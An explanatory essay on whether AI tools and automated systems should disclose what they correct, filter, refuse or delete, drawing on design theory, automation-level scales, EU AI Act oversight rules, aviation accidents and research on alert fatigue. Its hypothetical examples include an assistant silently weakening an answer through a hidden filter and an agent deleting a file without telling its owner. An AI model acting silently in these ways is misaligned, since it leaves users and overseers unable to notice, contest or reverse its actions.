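# When AI tools should show what they corrected, filtered, refused or did

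## What makes an AI intervention silent or visible?

An intervention is something an AI system does on its own initiative to a person's input, output, content or environment. Interventions are common in everyday software. A phone keyboard corrects spelling, a social network's filter hides a comment, and a chat assistant declines a request or passes it to a different model. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, files or websites, also change and delete files along the way. An intervention is silent if the affected person cannot tell that it has happened, and visible if the system shows it to them, at the time or afterwards. Engineers and interface designers were debating whether to show interventions decades before language models existed.

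There are several steps between silence and full visibility, and one misspelled word is enough to show them. Suppose someone writing an email types "recieve". The email program can handle it in five ways:

1. It changes the word without trace.
2. It changes the word and records the change in a log, such as a version history that the writer could open.
3. It changes the word and marks the new spelling in place, with a faint line underneath.
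4. It changes the word and announces the change in a message on the screen.
5. It changes nothing yet, and proposes "receive" for approval.

Each step leaves the writer less to do to find out about the correction and takes up more of the writer's attention. A log helps only people who know it exists and have a reason to look, so for most people step 2 is silent in practice. Step 1 probably harms nobody when the word is "recieve", but it can do harm with false positives, which are correct items that the system treats as a problem. If the word is a client's surname that resembles a common typo, the text goes out with the wrong name, and the writer finds out only if the client mentions it.

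A refusal fits on the same scale. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant about a drug interaction, and a classifier (a model that sorts requests into categories such as allowed and disallowed) flags the question. At step 1, the assistant returns a vaguer answer with no sign that a filter was involved. The hidden safeguards in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 raise the question of whether a provider may do this. At step 2, a usage log shows that the filter fired. At step 3, the answer carries a mark where something is missing, and at step 4 it opens by saying plainly that the assistant will not cover part of the question. At step 5, the assistant offers a narrower answer and asks whether the pharmacist wants it. Silence is worse here than in spelling correction. The email writer can reread the sentence and may remember what they typed, but the pharmacist has nothing to compare the answer with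 because the full answer never existed, and a weak answer caused by a filter looks much like one from a model that doesn't know.

An agent tidying a project folder may delete a file that looks like a leftover. It can leave the deletion unmentioned, record it in a command log, put a placeholder in the file's place, report it in its closing message, or propose it and wait for the owner to agree. The last two options differ much more here than they did for the typo, because without a backup, the owner reads the closing message too late to prevent the loss. Visibility and reversibility are therefore separate properties, and the scale measures only visibility.

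### What a system can reveal, and to whom

A settings page that mentions automatic correction is a policy disclosure. People can learn from it that the program may change their text, but not when it does. The faint line under a corrected word, such as "receive", is a notice that the program has made a particular change. Writers can't learn from either one why the program acted or how to undo the change. That requires a third feature, such as a menu with the original spelling, the rule the program applied and a button that restores the word.

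Disclosing a filter in a policy is easy, but it doesn't tell users which answers the filter changed. If a filter weakened one answer in every 200 and the policy stated that rate, a user would know only that any given answer had a 0.5% chance of being affected. Checking 200 answers to find one is rarely worth the effort, so a sensible user would ignore the policy and miss the weakened answer. A reliable notice would raise the probability to 1 for the affected answer and, just as usefully, lower it to about 0 for the other 199. But if the filter sometimes acted without a notice, an unmarked answer would prove little.

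It also matters who receives the information. Four parties come up repeatedly: the user, who works with the tool; the author, who wrote the material; the reader, who receives the result; and the operator, the organisation that runs the system and can usually see its logs. In the email example, the user and the author are the same person. When a platform's filter hides a comment, they are different people. The operator's records may list the removal while the author still sees the comment in its usual place and readers see a thread with no gap. The intervention is then at step 2 for the operator and step 1 for everyone else, so calling a system "transparent" means little without specifying to whom. Some people have none of these roles, such as a loan applicant whom a bank officer assesses using software the applicant never sees.

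### Calm technology and seamful design

Interface designers can draw on two older bodies of thought, both of which trace back to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC. Weiser envisioned ubiquitous computing, with many small computers built into ordinary surroundings, and one of the goals was invisibility. "A good tool is an invisible tool," Weiser wrote in 1994, meaning that it should let people concentrate on the task. One of Weiser's examples was a car's 20 to 30 electric motors, which the driver never has to think about.

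In *Designing Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1995) distinguished the centre of attention from its periphery, which holds whatever people are attuned to without attending to it. A driver doesn't listen to the engine, for example, but notices at once when it makes an odd noise. Calm technology uses the periphery in this way, "informing without overburdening", and lets a signal move to the centre when it matters, so it isn't an argument for silent intervention.

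Weiser and Brown's main example was the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic hung from a small motor in a hallway ceiling, and the motor was wired to a nearby network cable so that it twitched with each passing bit of data. The string twitched slightly every few seconds when the network was quiet, and whirled loudly enough for people to hear from their offices when the network was busy. Weiser and Brown also compared offices that have a window onto the hallway with open-plan offices. Someone behind a window can notice a colleague passing and ignore it, whereas a person hovering beside an open desk demands a response. They concluded that the individual has to control what moves from the periphery to the centre.

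On the scale above, calm technology belongs near step 3. The string made imperceptible network traffic perceptible while demanding almost no attention, which is roughly what a faint underline does for a spelling correction. A correction without a trace leaves nothing in the periphery to notice. The essay argues from examples, reports no experiment and presents its ideas as incomplete. It therefore supports a design idea more than a finding about what people will notice.

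The other tradition starts from Weiser, who called seamlessness misleading and wanted systems with "beautiful seams". Seams are the places where a system's parts join imperfectly, or where its information about the world is uncertain. In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl pointed out that research programmes and companies had nevertheless turned invisibility into a demand for seamless integration. They proposed treating some seams as a resource for users.

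A mobile phone shows one seam in its network, signal strength, as a row of bars that people use to decide where to stand or whether to place a call. It hides another, the handover of a call from one transmitter to the next, because most people can't use that information. Some phones could display the current cell as an option. The implied test is whether a person can act on the information, and the option allows for differences between people.

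Their best evidence comes from a chase game that ran on the streets of Sheffield for two days in 2001. Three runners with satellite positioning pursued 214 online players across a shared map. The positioning was off by 12.4 metres on average and by as much as 106 metres, with larger errors in narrow streets. On the first day the runners struggled to catch players. By the second they had learned where the positioning worked well and waited for players to enter those areas, which changed the balance of the game. The online players, most of whom took part only briefly, reacted without allowing for the error. This is one game with three professional performers, but it shows people turning a flaw to their advantage once they can perceive it. That advantage can come at the expense of people who can't perceive the flaw.

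Chalmers and MacColl also criticised a design of their own, a museum system whose map showed a visitor carrying a handheld computer as a precise point, although sensor uncertainty could make the point jump by up to two metres. They judged it "excessively seamless" and thought a blurred area might have worked better. They listed four policies for presenting uncertain information: show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, show the uncertainty, or exploit it. A keyboard that replaces a word with its best guess without marking the change follows the second policy. They did not claim that seams are always good, noting that legal, medical and educational settings may call for consistency over adaptation.

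### Seamful design applied to AI

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. The paper defines a seam as a mismatch between the assumptions behind an AI system and the conditions of its use. In its running example, a loan officer named Nadia uses a fictional program that rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The program lists the factors behind its decision, and nothing looks wrong. Nadia can't see that the program, last updated in 2020, allows applicants only three active loans, while a 2021 rule change raised the limit to five. Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known this, she could have sent the case for manual review.

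The study had 43 participants. Most worked with AI as researchers, data scientists, product managers, designers or ethics specialists, and five were loan officers. In video sessions that averaged 65 minutes, each participant worked through the lending story on a shared whiteboard. They began with a breakdown, such as officers relying too heavily on the software. The researchers then asked what a development team could do to cause that breakdown. The answers pointed to seams at six stages, from data collection to later updates. Finally, the participants chose which seams to show the loan officer, including only those that would help the officer act on the recommendation, contest it, or adapt it to a purpose the designers had not planned for.

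The participants wrote 85 seams in total and chose to show 47. Of those, 35 concerned the system in use rather than its data, training or testing. Several participants worried about overwhelming the officer. Others expected conflict inside companies, since a product team and an ethics team may disagree about which flaws a customer should see.

The study can't show that seams help the people who would see them. Nobody used a working lending tool, and the researchers did not compare decisions made with and without the extra information. Much of the evidence is praise from volunteers who had just learned the method from its inventors. The team had selected these volunteers partly for their detailed sign-up answers. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative", which seems right. The study included only five loan officers, and it uses "user" to mean the officer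 throughout. Nobody took part as an applicant, and Ahmed, who stands to lose the loan, is a character in the story.

This work differs from the problem of silent intervention in another way. The outdated loan limit was already in the software before Ahmed applied, so showing it to Nadia is closer to disclosing a policy than to giving notice of a particular intervention. Somebody still has to connect the limit to Ahmed's four loans.

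### The ten levels of automation

Engineers had put the question of informing people onto a scale long before this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and their report is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, reproduces the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. In paraphrase it runs as follows:

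| Level | What the computer does | When the human finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The human does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Before any action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Before any action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Before any action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Before any action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Before the action, with a deadline |
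| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Afterwards, every time |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Afterwards, sometimes |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Possibly never |

At every level from 7 upwards, the computer acts without asking, but the levels differ in whether the human hears about it. Level 7 covers both the marked and the announced spelling correction, level 8 resembles the log, and level 10 resembles the change without trace. Level 9 has no counterpart among the five treatments of "recieve", and it may be the most misleading, because people who receive some reports can easily assume that no report means nothing happened. Human-factors researchers call it an automation surprise when a machine does something its operator did not expect, and the upper levels create many opportunities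 for such surprises.

Shneiderman objects that the scale has only one dimension, so any gain in automation must mean a loss of human control. Shneiderman would measure the two separately and aim for high levels of both. The spelling example supports this. A program that corrects every typo, underlines each correction and restores the original at a tap is highly automated, yet the writer stays in charge. The scale puts it at level 7 of 10, above a program that asks permission each time, and does not account for the undo function. The scale also fits filtering poorly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A filter that hides a message works at the first stage, where the person sees no action to ask about.

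The upper levels are rare in at least one field. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to tools in which a person and a program share the work of exploring data, and found only five levels in use. In the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the human. One tool, Voyager, designed whole charts by itself, but its successor instead offered partial designs that the user could finish by hand. Designers who set out to share the work are unlikely to build silent tools, though, so the finding is weak evidence about keyboards, spam filters or chat assistants.

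### Oversight and Article 14

Oversight is a person's ability to notice what a system does, understand it, and stop or reverse it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that the ability to review a system is inseparable from the ability to intervene, and that review is a precondition of continuous control. For example, if a driver sees a group of small children approaching while the car is parking itself, the driver should be able to pause the manoeuvre and let it resume once they have passed. Herrmann wants an interface that gives a selective view of the automated process, shows which actions the person can take, and makes each action quick to start, end and revise.

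Herrmann wants people to oversee a system selectively rather than watch its every move. If they had to correct it over and over, it would be better to replace or reconfigure it, and constant suspicion creates extra work and makes people and machine perform worse together. Under this kind of oversight, a system can often work without drawing attention, provided that a person can tell when to look.

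The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it in any particular situation, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces, though no button or label can guarantee that awareness.

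These provisions do not require a notice for each intervention. A detailed log and a competent person who reads it might be enough. But the right to reverse an output is of little use to someone who cannot tell that the system has changed anything, so a fully silent intervention seems hard to reconcile with the article. The stop button is the exception, because a person can halt a whole system without knowing about any single action.

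These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 14. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the affected uses. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 as the date for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A real lending program like Nadia's would therefore come under Article 14 in December 2027, while an ordinary spelling corrector probably never would.

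## What do people lose when a system acts without telling them?

People can't oversee a system unless they know roughly what it is doing. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, learned much of what they know about how people lose this understanding from aircraft, where recorders capture what the machine did and investigators can ask the crew what they thought was happening. The researchers describe a pattern in which something goes wrong and an automatic system compensates for it. Because the compensation works, the people in charge notice little change, and their understanding goes out of date. Eventually the system reaches the limit of what it can correct, and people have to take over when the problem is largest and they know least about it.

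### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet. As the four engines sped up after some turbulence, the one on the far right lagged behind and then lost all power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) includes flight-recorder data that show the next two minutes in detail.

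With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left instead. It could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | The engine is lagging and fails 12 seconds later |
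| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | The aircraft is slowing down |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The aircraft begins to descend |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain switches the autopilot off |

The aircraft was losing speed, so the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds the wheel was back at its centre, and the correction was gone. The aircraft rolled onto its back, pointed almost straight down and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew were in cloud and did not believe their instruments, and the captain regained control only at about 9,500 feet. The dive tore large pieces off the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

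In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this accident to argue that the problem in cockpits was poor feedback, not too much automation, as was commonly thought. He imagined a captain handing control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, the flying is automatic in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, saying something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot made the same corrections without comment.

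Two other incidents support the argument. In one, reported in 1987, an autopilot held an aircraft level while fuel leaked from one wing. The flight engineer mentioned an odd gauge reading without understanding it, which prompted the captain to look around, notice that the wheel had turned to the right, and discover that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The other, a landing crash in 1979, involved no automation. The captain had stopped answering the first officer's calls, possibly because of a fatal heart attack, but the first officer learned nothing from the silence because this captain hardly ever answered calls.

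In both autopilot cases, the crew could have seen the wheel move. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer missed the turned wheel again, despite having read the report of the original incident. This was only one trial, but it gives some reason to doubt that a log or a small status icon is enough to inform people.

The NTSB blamed the captain of Flight 006 more than Norman did. Norman wrote that the crew had too little time to find the cause and act. According to the NTSB, they knew about the engine and had more than enough time. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without any such upset. The board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to watch the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Boeing had told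 pilots in its training manual to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. But the board also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Only the falling airspeed and the wheel showed that things were getting worse, and the captain did not regularly check the wheel.

The recorder data seem to support each account for a different minute. For about a minute after the engine failed, the aircraft was nearly level and only the wheel showed the problem, which fits Norman's account. From 10:13:58, the growing bank was visible on the attitude display, right next to the airspeed indicator, but the captain did not notice it for another 52 seconds. A message from the autopilot at 10:13:10 might well have prevented the dive, but the lack of one explains the captain's delay in the first minute much better than in the second.

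### Automation surprises

Flight crews also run into trouble when nothing has broken. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) described how an automation surprise develops, drawing on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports, conversations with pilots and their 1997 work with Billings. A pilot enters a value that means something different in the autopilot's current mode, or the autopilot changes mode by itself. The autopilot is then set to do something the pilot doesn't expect. Crews usually discover this from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then, they may have little time to recover.

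Pilots in these situations ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A notice covers only the first question. Woods and Sarter thought designers particularly neglected what the system would do next, because most displays showed only the current settings. Their model of a good display was the moving map, which shows a crew at a glance where the aircraft is heading.

They found that surprises were most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback. Most surprises in real flights had no serious consequences, because skilled crews caught them or worked around the automation. Training managers told them that the most important thing to learn is when to switch the automation off. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still called such surprises a significant safety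 concern and described a field divided over remedies. One camp starts from what an individual operator should have known and noticed, and the other from how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

Boeing's 737 MAX had all the conditions that Woods and Sarter listed. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without instruction from the pilots when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS before the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash.

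A large wheel beside the pilots' knees turned whenever MCAS acted, so the Lion Air crew could see that something was moving the controls. But they lacked the policy disclosure, because nobody had told them that a system existed that would do this, or why it might start again after they had countered it. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but the second still happened, so knowing that a system exists is evidently not enough to control it in an emergency.

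Norman, Woods and Sarter did not want machines to report everything. Norman cited cockpit alarms as a bad way to inform people, because each instrument sounded its own buzzer at its own fixed threshold. He compared badly designed feedback to a nagging back-seat driver. Woods and Sarter expected that a sound for every automatic adjustment would "say too much". They wanted a signal when the system was working unusually hard or nearing its limit, and they wanted it to grow stronger in stages. Norman thought such a signal would be easy to program for one known fault, but that engineers in 1989 could not build a machine that would detect in general when it was compensating more than usual. Language models can now produce that kind of warning about almost any task, but the warning may be inaccurate or badly timed.

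### What happens when people have to take over

Accident reports can show that a mechanism exists, but they come from flights that went badly. Experiments can also count how often automation helped. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or when it leaves the person less say, as on the ten-level scale.

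Because few of the studies had published effect sizes, the meta-analysis compared rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people performed, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result ranges from +1, if performance improved with every increase in automation, to −1, if it declined with every increase.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
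|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. These figures show how consistent the direction was but don't measure how much worse people did. The workload result was borderline, and four of the 11 studies of situation awareness found no effect.

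The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six seem to have measured that, so the number deserves little weight. Still, people who only watch may plausibly lose track of a situation they would follow if they had to choose each action.

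*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in 204 students who played air traffic controller for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation found aircraft on a collision course and moved one out of the way. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether they would come too close. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts. Students whose automation moved aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms.

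The meta-analysis and this experiment both vary how much the machine does, but neither compares telling people with not telling them, so neither tests silence directly. In the experiment, the more powerful automation recorded each of its actions in an on-screen event log. When it missed a conflict, it recorded nothing, and a missing entry is hard to notice. Telling people what a system did therefore does little to help them catch what it failed to do. For that, they would need to see what it had checked or how sure it was.

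Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the whole system, and would rather base design principles on observation. Their objection is a fair reason to distrust exact figures, such as 12.1 seconds, outside the simulator, but it seems a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which the accident reports also suggest.

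### Does showing more of the system help?

If the problem is a lack of feedback, people should do better when they can see more of what a system is doing. Researchers call this transparency. A prominent model divides it into three levels, which are similar to the pilots' questions: what the system is trying to do, the reasoning behind its advice, and what will probably happen if the person follows it.

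Reviews of this research often report that people with more transparent systems use the automation more accurately, without taking longer to decide or feeling a heavier workload. But the evidence base is small. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of research on safety-critical work, included 17 controlled experiments. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* covered ten studies and could not establish an average improvement in task performance. Transparency may still have helped in some of those studies, since an average over ten different displays and tasks can easily hide a benefit, but designers can't assume that adding information will help.

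The kind of information a system gives people probably matters. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with a machine's suggestions. When a more transparent display gave them information about the case in front of them, they judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Some participants also received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, with an instruction to take their time and check the display carefully, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

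The result on workload is a little surprising, because more information means more to read. One explanation is that the display saves people the effort of working out what the machine is doing. Another is that volunteers in a laboratory have nothing else to do. They also knew that each suggestion came from a machine and were waiting for it, unlike people who don't know that a system has intervened.

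### How far this carries to consumer software

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and their skills were probably closer to those of ordinary users than to those of airline captains. But they had practised the task, and their job was to watch the system and step in, which is nobody's job when a phone corrects a message. The students in the air traffic experiment also saw the automation miss one conflict in five. People have far less reason to pay attention to a tool that goes wrong once in a thousand times.

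Cars are the closest thing to a test of how well the public monitors automation. In a later essay about them, Norman repeated the warning that people who watch automation succeed for hundreds or thousands of hours will grow complacent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on partly automated cars as mixed, though some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often while the automation was on. Drivers have a licence, a legal duty to pay attention and their own safety at stake. Someone using an email program has none of these reasons to keep watch, so it would be unwise to rely on users of everyday software to catch silent errors.

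That still leaves open how much harm the errors do, and the cockpit is a poor comparison for small corrections. When a keyboard fixes "recieve", no problem builds up unseen, and the writer never has to take over within seconds.

Other software can also hide a growing problem, as the autopilot did on Flight 006. Suppose a shop owner has an assistant import a supplier's price list of 1,000 items each month, and the assistant repairs any price in the wrong format. It repairs four in January, 60 in February and 900 in March, because the supplier is gradually switching to a new system. In April it can't read the file at all, and the owner has to fix the problem on the day the new prices take effect. Nobody would want 900 notices, and a notice about an individual price wouldn't show that repairs were increasing. A single line in February giving that month's count next to January's would show the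 increase, and so serve the same purpose as the first officer's remark.

The comparison with aviation fails in a more worrying way for filters and refusals. A crew that misunderstands its autopilot usually finds out because the aircraft starts to do something strange, but the pharmacist who receives a deliberately vague answer may never know to rephrase the question, complain or look elsewhere. Aviation research offers little help with errors that are never discovered, since accident investigators and experimenters mostly study failures that somebody eventually detects.

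## Do notices help, or do people stop reading them?

Having software report everything it does could help people find and correct errors they would otherwise miss. The best argument against it is that people will stop reading the reports, because they can attend to only so many and most reports about rare problems turn out not to matter. An unread notice protects people no better than silence, and it may leave them worse off if the operator can later cite it as proof of having told them.

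### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose an email program checks outgoing messages and warns the sender when one seems to be going to the wrong person. It catches 95% of the misdirected messages and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If 1% of messages are misdirected, 10,000 messages give these results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
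| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings are right, or about 16%. The program misjudges just one correct message in 20, but there are 99 correct messages for every misdirected one, so the false warnings far outnumber the true ones. More generally, let p be the share of cases that are problems, s the share of problems that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then:

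share of warnings that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Catching every misdirected message would raise the share of correct warnings only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 49%, and a rate of 0.1% would raise it to 91%. The share also depends on how often people misdirect messages, which engineers don't control. If people misdirected only one message in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the original program's warnings would be right.

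The chance that a sender's first five warnings are all false is about 42%, so many people will decide that the warning means nothing before they ever see a true one. Someone who dismisses every warning unread will be right 84% of the time. Dismissing them can even be sensible, because checking 590 warnings at 20 seconds each takes more than three hours, or about two minutes for every misdirected message found. That time is well spent if the message contains medical records, but not if it is a lunch invitation. However, people who get used to dismissing warnings about lunch invitations will also dismiss warnings about medical records. If senders check only a random half of the warnings, the program in effect catches 47.5% of the misdirected messages.

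Most of the research is about warnings, and it does not transfer directly to interventions, because a warning leaves the decision to the person and an intervention does not. Suppose the same program had blocked the 590 messages instead of warning about them. It would have blocked 495 messages that should have gone out, so a notice of each block would have given the sender something to fix 84% of the time. False positives make warnings tiresome, but here they would make the notices useful. If a spelling corrector is right 99 times in 100, only one notice in 100 gives the writer anything to undo. The case against showing everything is therefore strong for interventions that are nearly always right, and much weaker for inaccurate filters.

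### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with frequent alerts. When a physician prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other medicines, and interrupts with an alert if it finds a conflict. The physician can change the order or override the alert.

Physicians override most of these alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%, except for serious overdose alerts, which physicians overrode only about a quarter of the time. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar range of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts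 in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average of 90%, and O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found 80%.

Physicians who override alerts haven't necessarily stopped reading them, because many overrides are correct. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues covered, more than a third of the alerts were false positives. Even when an alert was accurate, the physician often had a good reason to go ahead, such as the patient having tolerated the drug before. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of physicians' overrides of valid alerts. Three studies measured harm and found adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of them also assessed whether the physician could have prevented the harm. One found preventable harm after 0.8%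 of overrides, and the other found none.

The newer evidence is less reassuring. Poly and colleagues found that experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether physicians are making mistakes.

There are some signs of alert fatigue. At one hospital in Boston, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to about 75% in five years. In a British survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. Busy shifts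 probably bring more alerts and leave less time to read them, so the alerts may not be the whole cause. Labelling alerts by severity did not reliably help. In one study, physicians overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious.

Nobody can say how many alerts physicians override because of fatigue, since researchers have no agreed way to measure fatigue. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at what happened to patients. From the hospital evidence, it seems fairly clear that many alerts waste physicians' time, but much less clear that the excess alerts make them miss real dangers.

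### What repetition does to attention

An accurate warning can also lose its effect through habituation, which means people pay less attention to a signal they see often. One common explanation is that the brain builds a model of a familiar sight and responds less to anything that matches it.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, a type of brain scan, to study how people respond to repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning that changes its appearance, and people habituated to it substantially less. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also found less habituation to the polymorphic warning.

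A drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people will make worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tried to connect the two in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them 260 images a day, mostly warnings. The average number of points where participants' eyes rested per viewing fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

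Few people see that many warnings in a day, so the researchers then ran a field experiment with 102 students using their own phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. About a third of the warnings included a permission the students had been told never to accept, such as deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these forbidden permissions before they started. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

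At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The students may also have relaxed because the apps were safe, so nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But this was equally true in both groups, so it can't explain the gap of 21 percentage points between them. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from lost attention rather than a considered judgement that the risk was small. If an assistant ends every answer with the same line about possible changes, users will probably stop paying attention to it, even if it is always true.

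### Browser warnings

People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, using data from users who had agreed to share it. The study covered malware warnings, for sites that can infect a computer; phishing warnings, for sites that trick people into giving up passwords; and SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify that a site is what it claims to be.

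| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people obeyed them. People ignored SSL warnings far more often, and those warnings often result from harmless faults, such as a badly configured server. This is consistent with people ignoring warnings more when many are false, although the study could not measure how many SSL warnings were false.

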